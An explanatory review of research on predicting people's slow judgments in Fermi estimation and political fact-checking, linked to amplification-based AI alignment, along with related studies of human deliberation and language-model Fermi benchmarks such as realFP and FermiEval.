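Each system does better on one target. To predict Alice perfectly, a system has to account for the mistakes she tends to make. Having more information than she does helps only if the system can also predict where her research will stop.

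The project used verdicts from PolitiFact, an American fact-checking organisation, as the "ground truth" for political claims. Evans and colleagues note that such a verdict is itself "an especially slow judgment" by an expert, and the slides say that some of these labels are wrong. The researchers computed the answers to the Fermi questions themselves, so those labels are much closer to the truth.

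The prediction target also changed during the project. In the 2017 pilot, algorithms tried to predict the computed answer or PolitiFact's verdict, which stood in for the result of long deliberation. In the 2018 report, they tried to predict the probability that each participant gave after a few minutes. A good result in the pilot would have been evidence of skill at estimation or fact-checking, whereas one in 2018 could also come from knowing that a certain participant rarely gives a probability far from 50%.

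### What a good score would mean

In the 2018 version, a system predicted the probabilities that people gave after the longest time allowed. Its score was the mean squared error of those predictions on pairs of people and questions held back for the test.

The project aimed for calibrated prediction, with confident answers only where an algorithm had learned a pattern. Ought wanted a system to recognise an unfamiliar situation and respond cautiously, for example by asking a person for guidance. Nobody on the project proposed treating a good score as a sign that general intelligence had been achieved.

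The score does not measure very well whether a system knows how uncertain it is. Suppose a system predicts that Alice will answer 50%. It may have good reason to think that she will give up and answer 50%, or it may expect her to end at either 0% or 100% and have no idea which. The system predicts 50% in both cases, so the score can't reflect the difference in its uncertainty. Measuring that would require the system to give a probability for each answer Alice might settle on.

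The test also doesn't isolate unfamiliar questions. Evans and colleagues drew the test pairs at random from the whole dataset, so the same people and questions could appear in training, and a system might already have seen how other participants answered a question. Testing the ability that Ought described would require keeping whole questions, and preferably whole subjects, out of the training data.

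### Distillation and amplification

The project's longer-term purpose was AI alignment, or keeping AI systems in line with human preferences even when their abilities exceed ours. One approach is to train a system to make each decision as a person would, instead of giving it a goal to pursue by any means. Evans and colleagues argue that this is promising only if the system imitates careful decisions. The slides describe an agent that always takes the action a person would rate highest after, say, five days of thought. Since nobody can wait five days for every action, the agent needs a fast way to predict the rating.

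Ajeya Cotra's essay *Iterated Distillation and Amplification* (2018) describes a plan by the researcher Paul Christiano for repeatedly improving the imitated judgments. The plan resembles the training of AlphaGo Zero, a program that plays the board game Go. A neural network suggests promising moves, and a slow search uses those suggestions to look ahead and choose better ones. The network then learns to predict the search's choices directly, which makes the next search stronger.

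In Christiano's plan, a person takes the place of the search procedure. Suppose the aim is to build a personal assistant:

1. A system learns to imitate how a person would do the job.
2. The person does the job again with many copies of the system to help. One copy finds a time for a meeting while another balances the client's budget, and the person combines their work. This step is amplification, because the group can do better than the person alone.
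3. A new system learns to produce the group's decisions quickly, without the group. This is distillation.
4. The person repeats the process with copies of the new system.

In the early rounds, the helpers add little, so the amplified judgment is close to what a person would conclude with more time. Distilling that judgment is much the same problem as predicting a slow judgment, so Ought treated the three tasks as a simplified test domain.

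Cotra writes that the plan can work only if neither distillation nor amplification loses anything important that the person wants, and if at least some people can keep improving their work, without limit, by delegating to assistants. Experiments on slow judgments provide evidence mainly about distillation. They provide little evidence about whether people can divide hard problems among helpers, which Ought was studying separately.

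In *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (2018), Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei tested the whole cycle on five toy problems. In one, a rule sends each of 64 items to another item, and the system must find where an item ends up after the rule is applied many times. One can find the result of 40 applications by asking where 20 lead, then asking where 20 more lead from there. The system learned from decompositions like this almost as quickly as from correct answers. It needed thousands or tens of thousands of example decompositions, while learning from correct answers took tens of millions of examples.

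However, no people took part in the experiments. A hand-written program split up the questions, and Christiano and colleagues say the results don't show whether people can decompose interesting real-world tasks. Fermi estimation looks like a natural next step, since people already solve Fermi questions by splitting them up. But the slow-judgment dataset contains only people's probabilities, without the steps that led to them. Evans and colleagues suggested recording those steps in future.

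### Can a task that no system can solve be a useful test?

If every system fails a test completely, researchers can't tell which is better. Stuart Shieber's *Lessons from a Restricted Turing Test* (1994) raises this problem about the Loebner prize, a contest for conversation programs. Shieber compares the Loebner prize with the Kremer prize for human-powered flight, which Henry Kremer set up in 1959 and a team won in 1977. The Kremer task was "just beyond the edge of the current technology", and completing it took no new basic science. By contrast, nobody ever won the prize a Paris newspaper offered for a human-powered flight to Versailles and back, at a time when a flight of one metre could win an award.

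In *Turing Test Considered Harmful*, Hayes and Ford (1995) object that the Turing test cannot measure partial progress, because a player who is unconvincing in 10% of what they say will almost always fail. This objection doesn't apply to the slow-judgment tasks, where even a small improvement lowers the mean squared error. Shieber's point still has some force, since a finely graded scale is of little use if every system gets nearly the same score. Evans and colleagues conceded that progress on their problem "may be difficult" at the time.

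Their main reply was that a system can identify which of its answers are reliable long before it can answer everything. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, provide good evidence for this from a related task, fact-checking sentences written by an AI model. Their system researched each sentence with a search engine. They ran it 50 times per sentence, took the most common verdict, and used the share of valid runs that gave that verdict as a measure of confidence.

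The system was right on 87.7% of 1,918 sentences, compared with 80.6% for the majority vote of human raters. But on the 280 sentences where its confidence was 62% or lower, the system was right on only 60.5%, compared with 71.3% for the majority vote. Giving those sentences to human raters raised overall accuracy to 89.3%, and to 91.3% when the raters could also see evidence that the system had found. Jain and colleagues chose the 62% threshold because it was among the best on the same sentences, so the gain might be a little smaller on new ones.

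The method has not worked as well elsewhere. Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, tried it on eight datasets, covering subjects from cultural knowledge to deception by AI systems. Anthropic's Sonnet model was right on 65.3% of the questions and groups of three people on 62.5%, but they made different mistakes, so someone who always knew which of the two to trust would have reached 78.0%. Across 260 combinations of dataset, confidence measure and type of human help, even the best rule for choosing between the people and the model did 0.3 percentage points worse, on average, than the better of the two alone.

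Shi and colleagues found that adjusting confidence scores to match accuracy more closely did not necessarily make the scores more useful for identifying errors.

The reply therefore justifies using very hard tasks to test reliability, provided the test measures whether a system can identify its own mistakes. It gives much weaker support for using them to test general ability, because a system with narrow skills can do well on this measure by recognising the few questions it can answer and declining the rest.

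A task can also become too easy to be informative. Shi and colleagues considered more than forty existing benchmarks and wanted ones on which their screening model scored below 70%, because a nearly perfect system leaves people little to correct. They rejected many because models already scored close to the maximum.

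## The experiment with people: fast and slow judgments, and the attempt to predict them

The slow-judgment team assumed that quick guesses contain useful information and that people improve on them when they have more time. They checked both assumptions in a paid pilot, which Evans described in the 2017 slides.

The team recruited 250 people for each of two tasks, Fermi estimation and political fact-checking, through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do short jobs for pay. They excluded anyone who failed a standard reasoning test. Each task had 500 statements, half of them true. Participants gave a probability that a statement was true and then had three chances to revise it. The deadlines for Fermi questions were 5, 20, 80 and 320 seconds after the start, and participants had a scratchpad for calculations. The deadlines for PolitiFact statements were 20, 60, 180 and 540 seconds,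 and participants could use a restricted version of Google. Everyone received base pay and a bonus that depended on their mean squared error. The pilot produced 37,562 responses.

### Whose accuracy rose in the pilot

Accuracy here means the share of statements for which the probability fell on the right side of 50%.

| | Fermi | PolitiFact |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 51% | 52% |
| Mean of quickest judgments | 59% | 56% |
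| Mean of slowest judgments | 79% | 65% |

The labels suggest that the team averaged the answers of everyone who had judged a statement, then checked whether the average was on the right side. If so, the rise from 59% to 79% on Fermi questions after five minutes of thought describes the group average, not a typical person. Such averages are often more accurate than the people behind them, because individual mistakes partly cancel out. If three people are each right 70% of the time and make their mistakes independently, the majority is right about 78% of the time. In the pilot, an average of 11 people judged each Fermi question and 7 judged each PolitiFact statement.

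Other results in the slides suggest that individuals gained less from extra time. On Fermi questions, Evans says that the top 20% of people did become more accurate or better calibrated. On PolitiFact questions, even the top 20% stopped improving after about 200 seconds.

Confidence rose much faster than accuracy. Most of the first answers to Fermi questions were 50%, and most of the final answers were 0% or 100%. Under squared error, someone who gives only those extreme answers must be right more than 75% of the time to beat a person who always says 50%. On PolitiFact, where even the averaged answers were right only 65% of the time, squared error tended to rise as people did more research, even though they got slightly more statements right.

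People also changed sides less often than one might expect. On PolitiFact, 12% of answers crossed 50% in the second period, 11% in the third and 5% in the last, and the Fermi figures were similar. Most participants used much less than the full time.

The team's rule for keeping participants also affects the averages. Everyone began with ten questions and could continue only if at least 70% of their answers so far were correct. More accurate people therefore contributed more answers, so the averages describe them better than they describe a typical recruit.

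The pilot also compared ways of dividing a fixed amount of human time between quick and longer judgments. Simple models predicted the right answers better when people made a fair number of longer judgments than when they spent most of the time on the quickest guesses. The quick guesses were informative, but they could not fully replace time for research and calculation.

### The main study

Evans and colleagues gave up on paid participants for the main study because they found it hard to design a payment scheme that encouraged honest effort without also encouraging people to look up the Fermi answers, which was against the rules. Participants could avoid the work by answering 50% every time, or get a nearly perfect score by searching for the quantities. The researchers instead used social media to recruit volunteers who wanted to get better at judging probabilities.

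The volunteers had 15 seconds to make a fast judgment on a Fermi question, another 60 seconds to revise it into a medium judgment, and another 180 seconds for a slow one. For PolitiFact statements, the periods were 30, 90 and 360 seconds. The maximum was therefore a little over four minutes for a Fermi question and eight minutes for a PolitiFact statement, far less than the five hours Ought had imagined for a careful judgment. People could also move on early, so some "slow" judgments took less than 30 seconds.

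| | Fermi | PolitiFact |
|---|---|---|
| Judgments | 18,577 | 7,974 |
| Users | 619 | 594 |
| Questions | 2,379 | 1,769 |
| Median questions per user | 5 | 5 |
| Slow judgments per question, roughly | 2.6 | 1.5 |

The last row follows from the totals because a third of the judgments were slow. With so few answers per person and per question, an algorithm had little chance to learn much about either.

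### Fermi questions from a script

In the pilot, a Python script generated the Fermi questions and their answers, and Ought later published a script to produce more. Some questions are about a single quantity, such as whether a blue whale weighs less than 50,000 kilograms or whether the drive from London to Amsterdam is shorter than 371 miles. Others combine unrelated quantities. One is whether the weight in pounds of $600 worth of quarters, multiplied by the area of Canada in square miles, is less than 328 million.

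There are 2,400 quarters in $600, and each weighs a little under six grams, so together they weigh about 30 pounds. Canada covers nearly four million square miles. The product of the two numbers is less than 120 million, so the statement is true, and an estimate of either one could be off by a factor of two without changing the answer.

Another question is whether the production budget of *The Force Awakens* in millions of dollars, minus the value in cents of three dimes and two pennies, minus the top speed of a horsefly, is less than 1,343. The horsefly is a distraction, because subtracting its speed can only make the result smaller. The answer is yes unless the film cost more than about $1.3 billion.

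Such combinations are an easy way to produce questions that nobody has seen before, but they remove part of what makes Fermi questions hard. In the classic question about the number of piano tuners in Chicago, the hard part is working out which quantities to estimate. The composite questions specify most of those quantities and how to combine them, so participants need only recall, rough arithmetic and some smaller decompositions, such as turning $600 into a number of coins. Their answers are therefore weaker evidence about general scientific reasoning than answers to the job-interview questions that Evans and colleagues had in mind when they called the task AI-complete.

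### The prediction problem

The algorithms had to predict people's slow judgments. Evans and colleagues write *h*(*q*, *u*, *t*) for the probability that user *u* gave to question *q* at time *t*, where *t* is 0 for a fast judgment, 1 for a medium one and 2 for a slow one. The algorithm's prediction is *ĥ*(*q*, *u*, *t*). If *T* is the set of question-user pairs held back for the test, and |*T*| is the number of pairs in it, the mean squared error is

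(1 / |*T*|) × Σ [*h*(*q*, *u*, 2) − *ĥ*(*q*, *u*, 2)]²

where the sum runs over every pair in *T*. The truth of the statement does not appear in the formula.

The researchers also wanted to know how well an algorithm would do with only a few slow judgments. They simulated this by hiding, or masking, some of the training data. Out of every 1,000 question-user pairs in the training set, the algorithm could see the following:

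| Masking | Fast judgment only | Fast and medium | Fast, medium and slow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unmasked | 0 | 0 | 1,000 |
| Light | 600 | 300 | 100 |
| Heavy | 900 | 70 | 30 |

For each pair in the test set, the researchers always removed the user's medium judgment of the same question from the training data, and removed the fast judgment with 80% probability. The algorithm had therefore seen the user's fast judgment in about one case in five.

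### The algorithms

Several of the methods came from collaborative filtering, the technique behind film recommendations. The simplest, *k*-nearest neighbours, finds people whose answers have resembled Alice's and predicts her answer to a question from theirs. Another uses singular value decomposition (SVD), which represents each person and each question by a short list of numbers, chosen so that combining a person's list with a question's list approximates the known answers. Neither method accounts for time, so Evans and colleagues treated Alice after 15 seconds and Alice after four minutes as two different people.

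Neural collaborative filtering also learns a list of numbers for each person and each question, but uses a neural network to turn those numbers into a sequence of fast, medium and slow answers. A linear version forces the answers to change by equal steps over time.

Hierarchical Bayesian linear regression pools everyone's judgments of a question, regardless of who made them, and fits a straight line through them over time. If people moved from 50% to 60% between their fast and medium judgments, the model would predict slow judgments somewhat above 60%. It does not use the text of the question.

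The researchers also included two "clairvoyant" models with access to the right answers. One predicts that everybody will give the right answer with full confidence. The other, called Clairvoyant Mean, checks whether a statement is true or false, then predicts the average answer that people give to statements of that kind.

These are the mean squared errors for the most informative rows:

| Algorithm | Fermi, unmasked | Fermi, heavy masking | PolitiFact, unmasked | PolitiFact, heavy masking |
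|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical regression | 0.098 | 0.114 | 0.123 | 0.127 |
| SVD | 0.102 | 0.112 | 0.124 | 0.127 |
| Neural collaborative filtering | 0.136 | 0.138 | 0.130 | 0.129 |
| Always guess 50% | 0.138 | 0.138 | 0.137 | 0.137 |
| Clairvoyant | 0.216 | 0.216 | 0.242 | 0.242 |
| Clairvoyant Mean | 0.111 | 0.111 | 0.112 | 0.112 |

Compared with always guessing 50%, the best model reduced the error by 29% on unmasked Fermi data but by only 10% on PolitiFact. The researchers had expected the neural models to do well because these models learn about people and questions and account for time, but on Fermi questions they hardly improved on a constant guess.

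The most encouraging result for the project's original idea came under heavy masking. With only 3% of the slow judgments left in the training data, SVD still had an error 19% lower than the constant guess on Fermi questions. Fast judgments had replaced slow ones fairly well, though partly because the two were so often alike.

The model with the best score on unmasked data, 0.098, used only other people's answers, not the text of the questions. Reaching that score therefore requires no skill at Fermi estimation, however much of it people need to answer the questions. The same model would have no data from which to predict answers to a question that nobody had answered before.

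### Why knowing the truth predicts people badly

The clairvoyant model, which always predicted the correct answer, did far worse than a model that always predicted 50%. Suppose a statement is true and a user gives it a probability of 0.7. The clairvoyant model predicts 1, so its squared error is 0.3², or 0.09. The constant prediction of 0.5 has a squared error of 0.2², or 0.04. The clairvoyant model's error is more than twice as large, even though the user leaned towards the correct answer.

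More generally, suppose a user gives probability *p* to the right answer. The clairvoyant model's squared error is (1 − *p*)², and the constant guess's is (*p* − 0.5)². The first minus the second is 0.75 − *p*, so the clairvoyant model beats the constant guess only if users put more than 75% on the right answer, on average.

This also lets us work out from the table how much the volunteers knew. On Fermi questions, the two scores differ by 0.078 (0.216 − 0.138), so the volunteers gave the right answer an average probability of about 67% (0.75 − 0.078). On PolitiFact, the average was between 64% and 65%.

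The clairvoyant model's scores also measure how well the volunteers judged the truth, because the squared difference between a person's answer and the correct one is the same whichever is treated as the prediction. After up to eight minutes with a search engine, the volunteers had a mean squared error of 0.242 on political claims, only slightly better than the 0.25 they would have scored by answering 50% every time. Their answers are therefore a very low standard for human fact-checking.

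Clairvoyant Mean does much better because it allows for people's doubts. For the user who gives a true statement a probability of 0.7, it predicts a value near the average, and its error is close to zero. Evans and colleagues thought its score suggested that the other algorithms could improve by using a strong language and reasoning model that accurately predicts the truth.

That hope fits PolitiFact better than Fermi. On PolitiFact, Clairvoyant Mean scored 0.112 and the best ordinary model 0.123, so there was room for improvement. On unmasked Fermi data, hierarchical regression already scored 0.098, well ahead of Clairvoyant Mean's 0.111. Other people's answers show how hard a question is, which can't be learned from the truth alone. If one true statement is obvious to everybody and another baffles everybody, Clairvoyant Mean makes the same prediction for both, while a model that sees a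 few answers can predict 95% for the first and 50% for the second.

A system that used both the truth and other people's answers might predict judgments better than one that used either alone, but the published results include no such system. Knowing the truth would help such a system only up to a point, because it would also have to predict when people will be wrong.

### What went wrong with the data

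Evans and colleagues concluded that their dataset was unlikely to be a good testing ground, and traced the trouble to three faults.

One problem was that fast and slow judgments were too similar. When the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) announced the project, it wrote that people give better answers in both domains when they have more time. On average they did, but the researchers had hoped for a much bigger difference. If most people's slow judgments match their fast ones, an algorithm can do well by copying the fast ones and has little chance to learn how thinking changes a person's mind. The proposed remedy was a task that needs more research than these two, and where each extra bit of work improves the answer slightly. People tend to stop when further effort seems unlikely to help, unless someone pays them well to continue.

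Differences in skill between people were also hard to distinguish from luck. The researchers sorted users by their scores on a random half of the Fermi data, then checked their scores on the other half. If some people are better than others, those who lead on one half should also lead on the other. Even after the researchers removed users with fewer than six judgments, the results were still consistent with the best two thirds of users being equally accurate. Collaborative filtering relies on people resembling each other in some respects and differing in others, so it could detect little in this data. More answers per person, practice rounds and less ambiguous questions would help.

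The form of the answers made this worse. Users chose from 20 probabilities, giving 95% to 100% on easy questions and staying between 50% and 55% on very hard ones. Slow judgments of true statements were generally between 60% and 100%. An algorithm that predicts 80% for every answer in that range has a squared error of at most 0.04, so even a perfect understanding of the individual could improve the score only slightly. Evans and colleagues suggested asking for richer answers, such as a number, a choice among many categories or a written review, although these would be harder to predict. They also suggested tasks in which people aren't all trying to guess the same truth. For example, a blogger reviewing a non-fiction book considers both whether the facts are right and whether the book was personally useful.

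Paper-preference prediction would have been a task of that kind, but too few volunteers rated papers. Ought directed machine-learning researchers to this part of its website, and far fewer people do such research than are willing to make Fermi estimates. The task also needs more data from each person. On a factual question, a model can learn from everyone's answers, but to predict a researcher's taste it needs enough of that researcher's own ratings to learn how they differ from other people's. Even on the tasks open to everybody, half the users stopped after five questions or fewer.

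The algorithms also could not use the wording of the questions. Questions varied a lot in difficulty, but recognising a hard one takes language skills and knowledge of the world. The dataset, with fewer than 2,500 examples, was too small for any algorithm to learn these. Evans and colleagues tried several language models, but these overfitted, meaning that they learned peculiarities of the training questions that did not carry over to new ones. The researchers proposed collecting millions of questions, mainly with fast judgments to keep the cost down, but admitted that nobody knew how well this would work.

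They also mentioned moving to a task where existing language models would already be useful, perhaps one related to sentiment analysis (detecting whether a text is positive or negative). This would make prediction easier but defeat much of the project's purpose, since people can usually tell at a glance whether a review is favourable. The difficulty with question text is also more outdated than the rest, since language models now learn about the world from enormous amounts of other text before anyone shows them a Fermi question. But better models don't solve the problem of volunteers whose first and last answers are nearly the same.

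### How people use the extra time

The dataset recorded people's answers but not their reasoning, so it doesn't explain much about why extra minutes helped so little. To study the reasoning directly, Salikutluk and Jäkel (2025), in *Deliberation in Guesstimation*, asked ten university students to think aloud while answering six Fermi questions each, such as how many smartphone users there are in Dhaka. The students gave a gut answer within 30 seconds and then had eight minutes to improve it.

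The students could search the web, which is more realistic than the ban in the earlier project. To make this possible, Salikutluk and Jäkel chose questions whose answers were behind paywalls or in unpublished data. Some of the answers appeared online before the second experiment, so the researchers had to replace those questions.

Errors are on a logarithmic scale, where 1 means that an answer is off by a factor of ten and 2 means a factor of a hundred. The gut answers had an average error of 1.56 (a factor of about 36), and the considered ones 1.46 (a factor of about 29). The difference was not statistically significant.

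The recordings showed that some students had misread a question or mistyped a sum. One question, about the number of films made by winners of the Oscar for Best Actress, could mean either the total or the average per actress. After Salikutluk and Jäkel corrected for these problems, the reduction in error became significant, with about 63% of answers improving. The corrections seem reasonable, since the recordings show what the students were trying to do. But the result depends on decisions the researchers made after seeing the data, and it comes from ten people. Anyone trying to predict people's actual answers would also have to account for the misreadings and typing errors.

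On the corrected data, gut answers were too low by a factor of more than six on average, while considered answers were nearly balanced between too high and too low. This was the clearest change, but individual answers still varied about as much as before. Errors can average to zero even when no answer is good, as when one student is ten times too high and another is ten times too low.

The students' most common move was to replace the question with an easier one, which they did 68 times. One student needed the number of applications to the Technical University of Darmstadt from the whole of Germany, couldn't find it, and used the figure for the University of Mannheim. Sometimes most of the change in an estimate came from a single fact, as when a student who had guessed 10,000 smartphone users in Dhaka raised the number after learning that millions of people live there. Students who found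 neither a useful substitute nor a way to split the question up often retyped the same search or went back to guessing. In a related study, the researchers gave people a brainstorming tool based on a language model to help when they got stuck like this, but it did not significantly improve their answers.

In the second experiment, 48 students also indicated how sure they were by adjusting the width of a bell curve around their estimate. If their confidence had been well judged, 80% of the results would have fallen between two particular marks on the scale. Only 26% did, even though Salikutluk and Jäkel compared each estimate with the group's median answer to allow for shared mistakes. The unfamiliar way of entering answers may partly explain this. Still, the students used less than five of their eight minutes on average, and overconfidence could be one reason they stopped early.

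Asking people to think again in a particular way has had modest effects. In Gomilsek, Hoffrage and Marewski (2024), *Fermian guesstimation can boost the wisdom-of-the-inner-crowd*, 285 people estimated facts about animals, such as the lifespan of a giant panda, and later estimated them again. Some participants had to think of two similar animals as a guide. Others had to assume that their first estimate was wrong and look for reasons, and a control group received no strategy. In every condition, the average of a person's two estimates was closer to the truth than the first estimate in about 52% to 54% of cases, with no reliable difference between strategies.

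On a measure that accounts for the size of errors, the Fermi-style strategy did better than looking for reasons to be wrong, though the results varied with how the researchers handled extreme values. The strategy is also only loosely a Fermi method, because comparing a panda with a bear is closer to the Darmstadt student's substitution than to splitting a quantity into parts. Gomilsek and colleagues found that the ranges people gave, which were meant to contain the true value 90% of the time, were too narrow, and that asking a second person helped more than asking the same person twice.

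### Decomposition in groups

The best evidence that decomposition helps comes from groups. Barrera-Lemarchand, Lescano-Charreau and colleagues (2026), in *Collective problem decomposition improves the wisdom of deliberative crowds*, put 500 people into online chatrooms in groups of four. Everyone first answered eight estimation questions alone, then each group discussed four of them and tried to agree on an answer to each. On a scale that allows different questions to be combined, the agreed answers had an average error of 0.72, compared with 1.18 for the average of the members' original answers.

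Ten raters read the conversations and judged how much each group had split the problem into parts and how much it had just compared and combined its members' first estimates. Groups that did more splitting tended to make smaller errors, but the correlation was weak (−0.20), accounting for about 4% of the variation.

Two of the conversations show how little the method can matter in a single case. Both groups estimated the number of steps inside the Obelisk in Buenos Aires, which has 206. One group traded guesses and settled on 250. The other compared the Obelisk to a building of 20 floors with perhaps 10 steps on each, which makes 200. Somebody then argued for 15 steps per floor, which makes 300, but somebody else thought that was too many, and the group also settled on 250.

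Barrera-Lemarchand and colleagues found that groups that split up the problem talked for longer, but the length of a group's conversation did not significantly predict its error. This may help explain the disappointingly small gap between fast and slow judgments in the 2018 dataset, where volunteers had extra time but no instructions on how to use it.

A weak correlation could have other causes, so Barrera-Lemarchand and colleagues ran a second study that assigned the method at random. Thirty groups watched video instructions to break the problem into smaller estimates, and another thirty watched instructions to share their initial numbers and combine them. The groups told to break the problem down made smaller errors, by about a quarter of a standard deviation, a modest effect that only just reached significance. Their agreed answers also beat 73% of their members' original estimates, compared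 with 63% in the groups told to combine numbers. No groups discussed the questions without instructions, so some of the gap might exist because telling people to combine their numbers keeps them from reasoning as they otherwise would.

A third study gave everyone the decomposition instructions and had 80 people work in groups of four and 80 work alone. On the questions they worked through, the people in groups improved on their first estimates by 0.69 standard deviations, and those working alone improved by 0.28. Both improved very little on questions they just answered a second time. Working through a problem therefore helped even people who were alone, but their gain could have come from the method or from a few more minutes of thought, because nobody in the study spent the same time alone without the instructions.

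## Benchmark tests: language models on Fermi estimation

In the 2018 dataset, people judged whether statements were true or false, so they could answer correctly even with a poor estimate of the quantity involved. Fermi benchmarks for language models require an estimate of the quantity itself and score it by its distance from the accepted answer.

### The mass of the atmosphere

The atmosphere example from Evans and colleagues starts with air pressure at sea level, about 101,000 newtons per square metre. Gravity pulls on each kilogram with a force of about 9.8 newtons, so the column of air above each square metre has a mass of 101,000 / 9.8, or about 10,300 kilograms.

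The other quantity is the area of the Earth. Someone who doesn't remember it can work it out from the radius *r*, which is about 6,370 kilometres. The surface of a sphere has an area of 4π*r*², which gives 5.1 × 10⁸ square kilometres, or 5.1 × 10¹⁴ square metres. The mass is therefore

(101,000 × 5.1 × 10¹⁴) / 9.8 ≈ 5.3 × 10¹⁸ kg.

This is slightly too high, because land above sea level has less air over it, but the difference is negligible for a Fermi estimate.

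The order-of-magnitude error is the base-10 logarithm of the estimate minus that of the accepted answer, so it is negative when the estimate is too low. These are the errors that some plausible mistakes would produce, taking 5.3 × 10¹⁸ kg as the accepted answer:

| Mistake | Estimate (kg) | Error | Within a factor of 3.2? | Within a factor of 10? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing the Earth's area as 10¹⁵ m² | 1.0 × 10¹⁹ | 0.29 | Yes | Yes |
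| Using the area of a disc, π*r*² | 1.3 × 10¹⁸ | −0.60 | No | Yes |
| Forgetting to divide by gravity | 5.2 × 10¹⁹ | 0.99 | No | Yes |
| Assuming sea-level density up to 100 km | 6.1 × 10¹⁹ | 1.07 | No | No |
| Leaving the area in square kilometres | 5.3 × 10¹² | −6.00 | No | No |

A factor of 3.2 is half an order of magnitude. Researchers use both thresholds, which give different results for two of these five estimates. The looser one also accepts the answer that leaves out gravity but rejects the one that assumes constant density, although the two are nearly equal. Another rule compares only the power of ten in scientific notation. It rejects the first estimate, which is less than twice the accepted answer, because one is written with 10¹⁹ and the other with 10¹⁸.

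A model's score can depend heavily on how close an estimate must be to count as correct. *Beyond Guesswork* (Abate, 2025) reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet gave the right power of ten for 59.5% of 158 questions and was within one power of ten for 93.7%. This is a company's blog post, written by the company's own AI system, so it is weak evidence about the model, but it still illustrates the effect of the threshold.

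### Two sets of questions

The standard benchmark is realFP, a set of 928 questions that Kalyan, Kumar and colleagues compiled from websites, quizzes and Fermi competitions for *How Much Coffee Was Consumed During EMNLP 2019?* (2021). Each question comes with an answer, supporting facts, and a short program that calculates the answer from the facts. The test set has 558 of the questions.

One question asks how many litres of water a school uses each week. The program multiplies 7 days by 18 litres per student per day and 516 students to get 65,016 litres. The method is sensible, but a school can have 100 students or 2,000, so an equally sensible answer could differ by a factor of five. Kalyan and colleagues acknowledge that the supporting facts are not always accurate and depend partly on the experience of whoever wrote them.

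If *A* is the accepted answer and *A*′ the model's, the realFP score is

max{0, 1 − ⅓ |log₁₀(*A*′/*A*)|}.

An answer loses a third of a point for each order of magnitude of error, and scores zero if it is off by a factor of 1,000 or more. Forgetting gravity in the atmosphere problem would still earn 0.67. The score avoids a sharp threshold, but an average of 0.67 could mean that every answer is off by a factor of ten, or that two thirds are perfect and the rest score zero.

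The other common source is the Science Olympiad, a competition for school students. In *LLMs are Overconfident*, Epstein, Winnicki and colleagues (2025) built a benchmark called FermiEval from 1,000 Olympiad questions, with 500 for testing. The answer key records only the power of ten for each answer, so 3 means 1,000.

One of their examples is to estimate how many pennies would cover the state of Pennsylvania. The answer key gives the exponent 13, meaning 10¹³, or ten trillion. Pennsylvania has an area of about 119,000 square kilometres, and a penny covers a little under 3 square centimetres. That makes about 4 × 10¹⁴ pennies, some forty times the number in the key, so a model that solved the problem correctly would lose marks.

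The meaning of the stored number is unclear. Epstein and colleagues describe it as the power of ten that best approximates the answer, but a later study treats it as the exponent in scientific notation. For the atmosphere, the first definition gives 19 and the second gives 18.

### Scores from 2021 to 2026

In 2021, Kalyan and colleagues trained Google's language model T5 on Fermi questions. It scored slightly less than 0.22, the score for answering "1,000" every time. A smaller network that converted an encoding of the question directly into a number did best.

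T5 sometimes scored well by accident. When asked how many people are in the air over Europe at any moment, it multiplied 10,000 people in the air by "10 stations in Europe". The result, 100,000, scored 0.98 because it was close to the accepted answer of 85,090.

Models have improved a lot since then. Liu, Rabat Villarreal and colleagues (2025), in *LLM for Complex Reasoning Task*, tested three models that were already rather old. The table gives each model's best score across several kinds of prompt. The 2026 result comes from Sentinel's *REALFP* (2026), a web page by a small project developing a new Fermi benchmark. The page describes the model only as a frontier model.

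| Year of publication | System | Average realFP score |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | T5, trained on Fermi questions | 0.21 |
| 2021 | Always answering 1,000 | 0.22 |
| 2021 | Smaller network | 0.32 |
| 2025 | GPT-3.5 | 0.42 |
| 2025 | Llama 3 | 0.47 |
| 2025 | GPT-4 | 0.50 |
| 2026 | Frontier model | 0.61 |

The frontier model's median score was 0.737, so half its answers were within a factor of about six of the correct value. It answered from a plain prompt that asked for its reasoning, so the result is weak evidence of what a model can do with a search engine and a calculator.

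The model's average score hardly changed with the length of the official solution. It was 0.61 on questions with at most two steps and 0.60 on those with five or more, which suggests that long chains of reasoning were not the main difficulty. The size of the answer mattered much more. The average was 0.67 for answers between 1 and 1,000, 0.53 for answers above a billion and 0.39 for answers below 1. Some of these low scores may come from mismatched units, which Sentinel lists among the possible causes of a bad result.

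### Why thirty answers are hardly better than one

The most detailed study of realFP, *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models in Fermi Estimation* (Fortuna and Bertalanič, 2026), collected 2.51 million answers from 15 smaller models that anyone can download. The models have 3 billion to 72 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). The study used the 529 test questions with a positive, finite answer, and most models answered each one about 350 times.

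Depending on the model, 12% to 34% of answers were within half an order of magnitude of the correct value, and 30% to 63% were off by more than a factor of 100. The most accurate model, gpt-oss-20b, had 34% of its answers within half an order of magnitude and 53% within a full order.

These figures probably understate what the models could do. The researchers turned off the models' extended thinking and asked for the final number before the reasoning. A language model writes in order, so reasoning that follows the answer can't improve it. In that respect, the results are closer to people's fast judgments than to their slow ones.

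The researchers tested whether averaging many answers would help, as it often does with groups of people. They used the geometric mean, which averages the logarithms, so that an answer ten times too high and one ten times too low cancel out. Combining thirty answers this way reduced the average error by just 1.7% for the median model and 5.4% for the model that improved most. If the answers had been independent and equally likely to be too high or too low on every question, the reduction would have been between 74% and 79%.

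To explain this, Fortuna and Bertalanič split the error of a model's *k*th answer to question *j* into parts:

error = μ + *c*ⱼ + *u*ⱼₖ

Here μ is the model's average error over all questions, *c*ⱼ is the additional error shared by all its answers to question *j*, and *u*ⱼₖ is the noise remaining in one answer. Suppose a model nearly always fails to divide by gravitational acceleration when it estimates the mass of the atmosphere. Its answers might range from 3 × 10¹⁹ to 8 × 10¹⁹ kg. Averaging them would remove most of the variation, but the result would still be about ten times too high.

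Let *A* now stand for the variance of *c*ⱼ across questions and *B* for the average variance of the noise. The shared fraction is ρ = *A* / (*A* + *B*), and its median across the models was 0.906. The number of independent answers that *N* answers are worth is

*N*ₑff = *N* / (1 + (*N* − 1)ρ).

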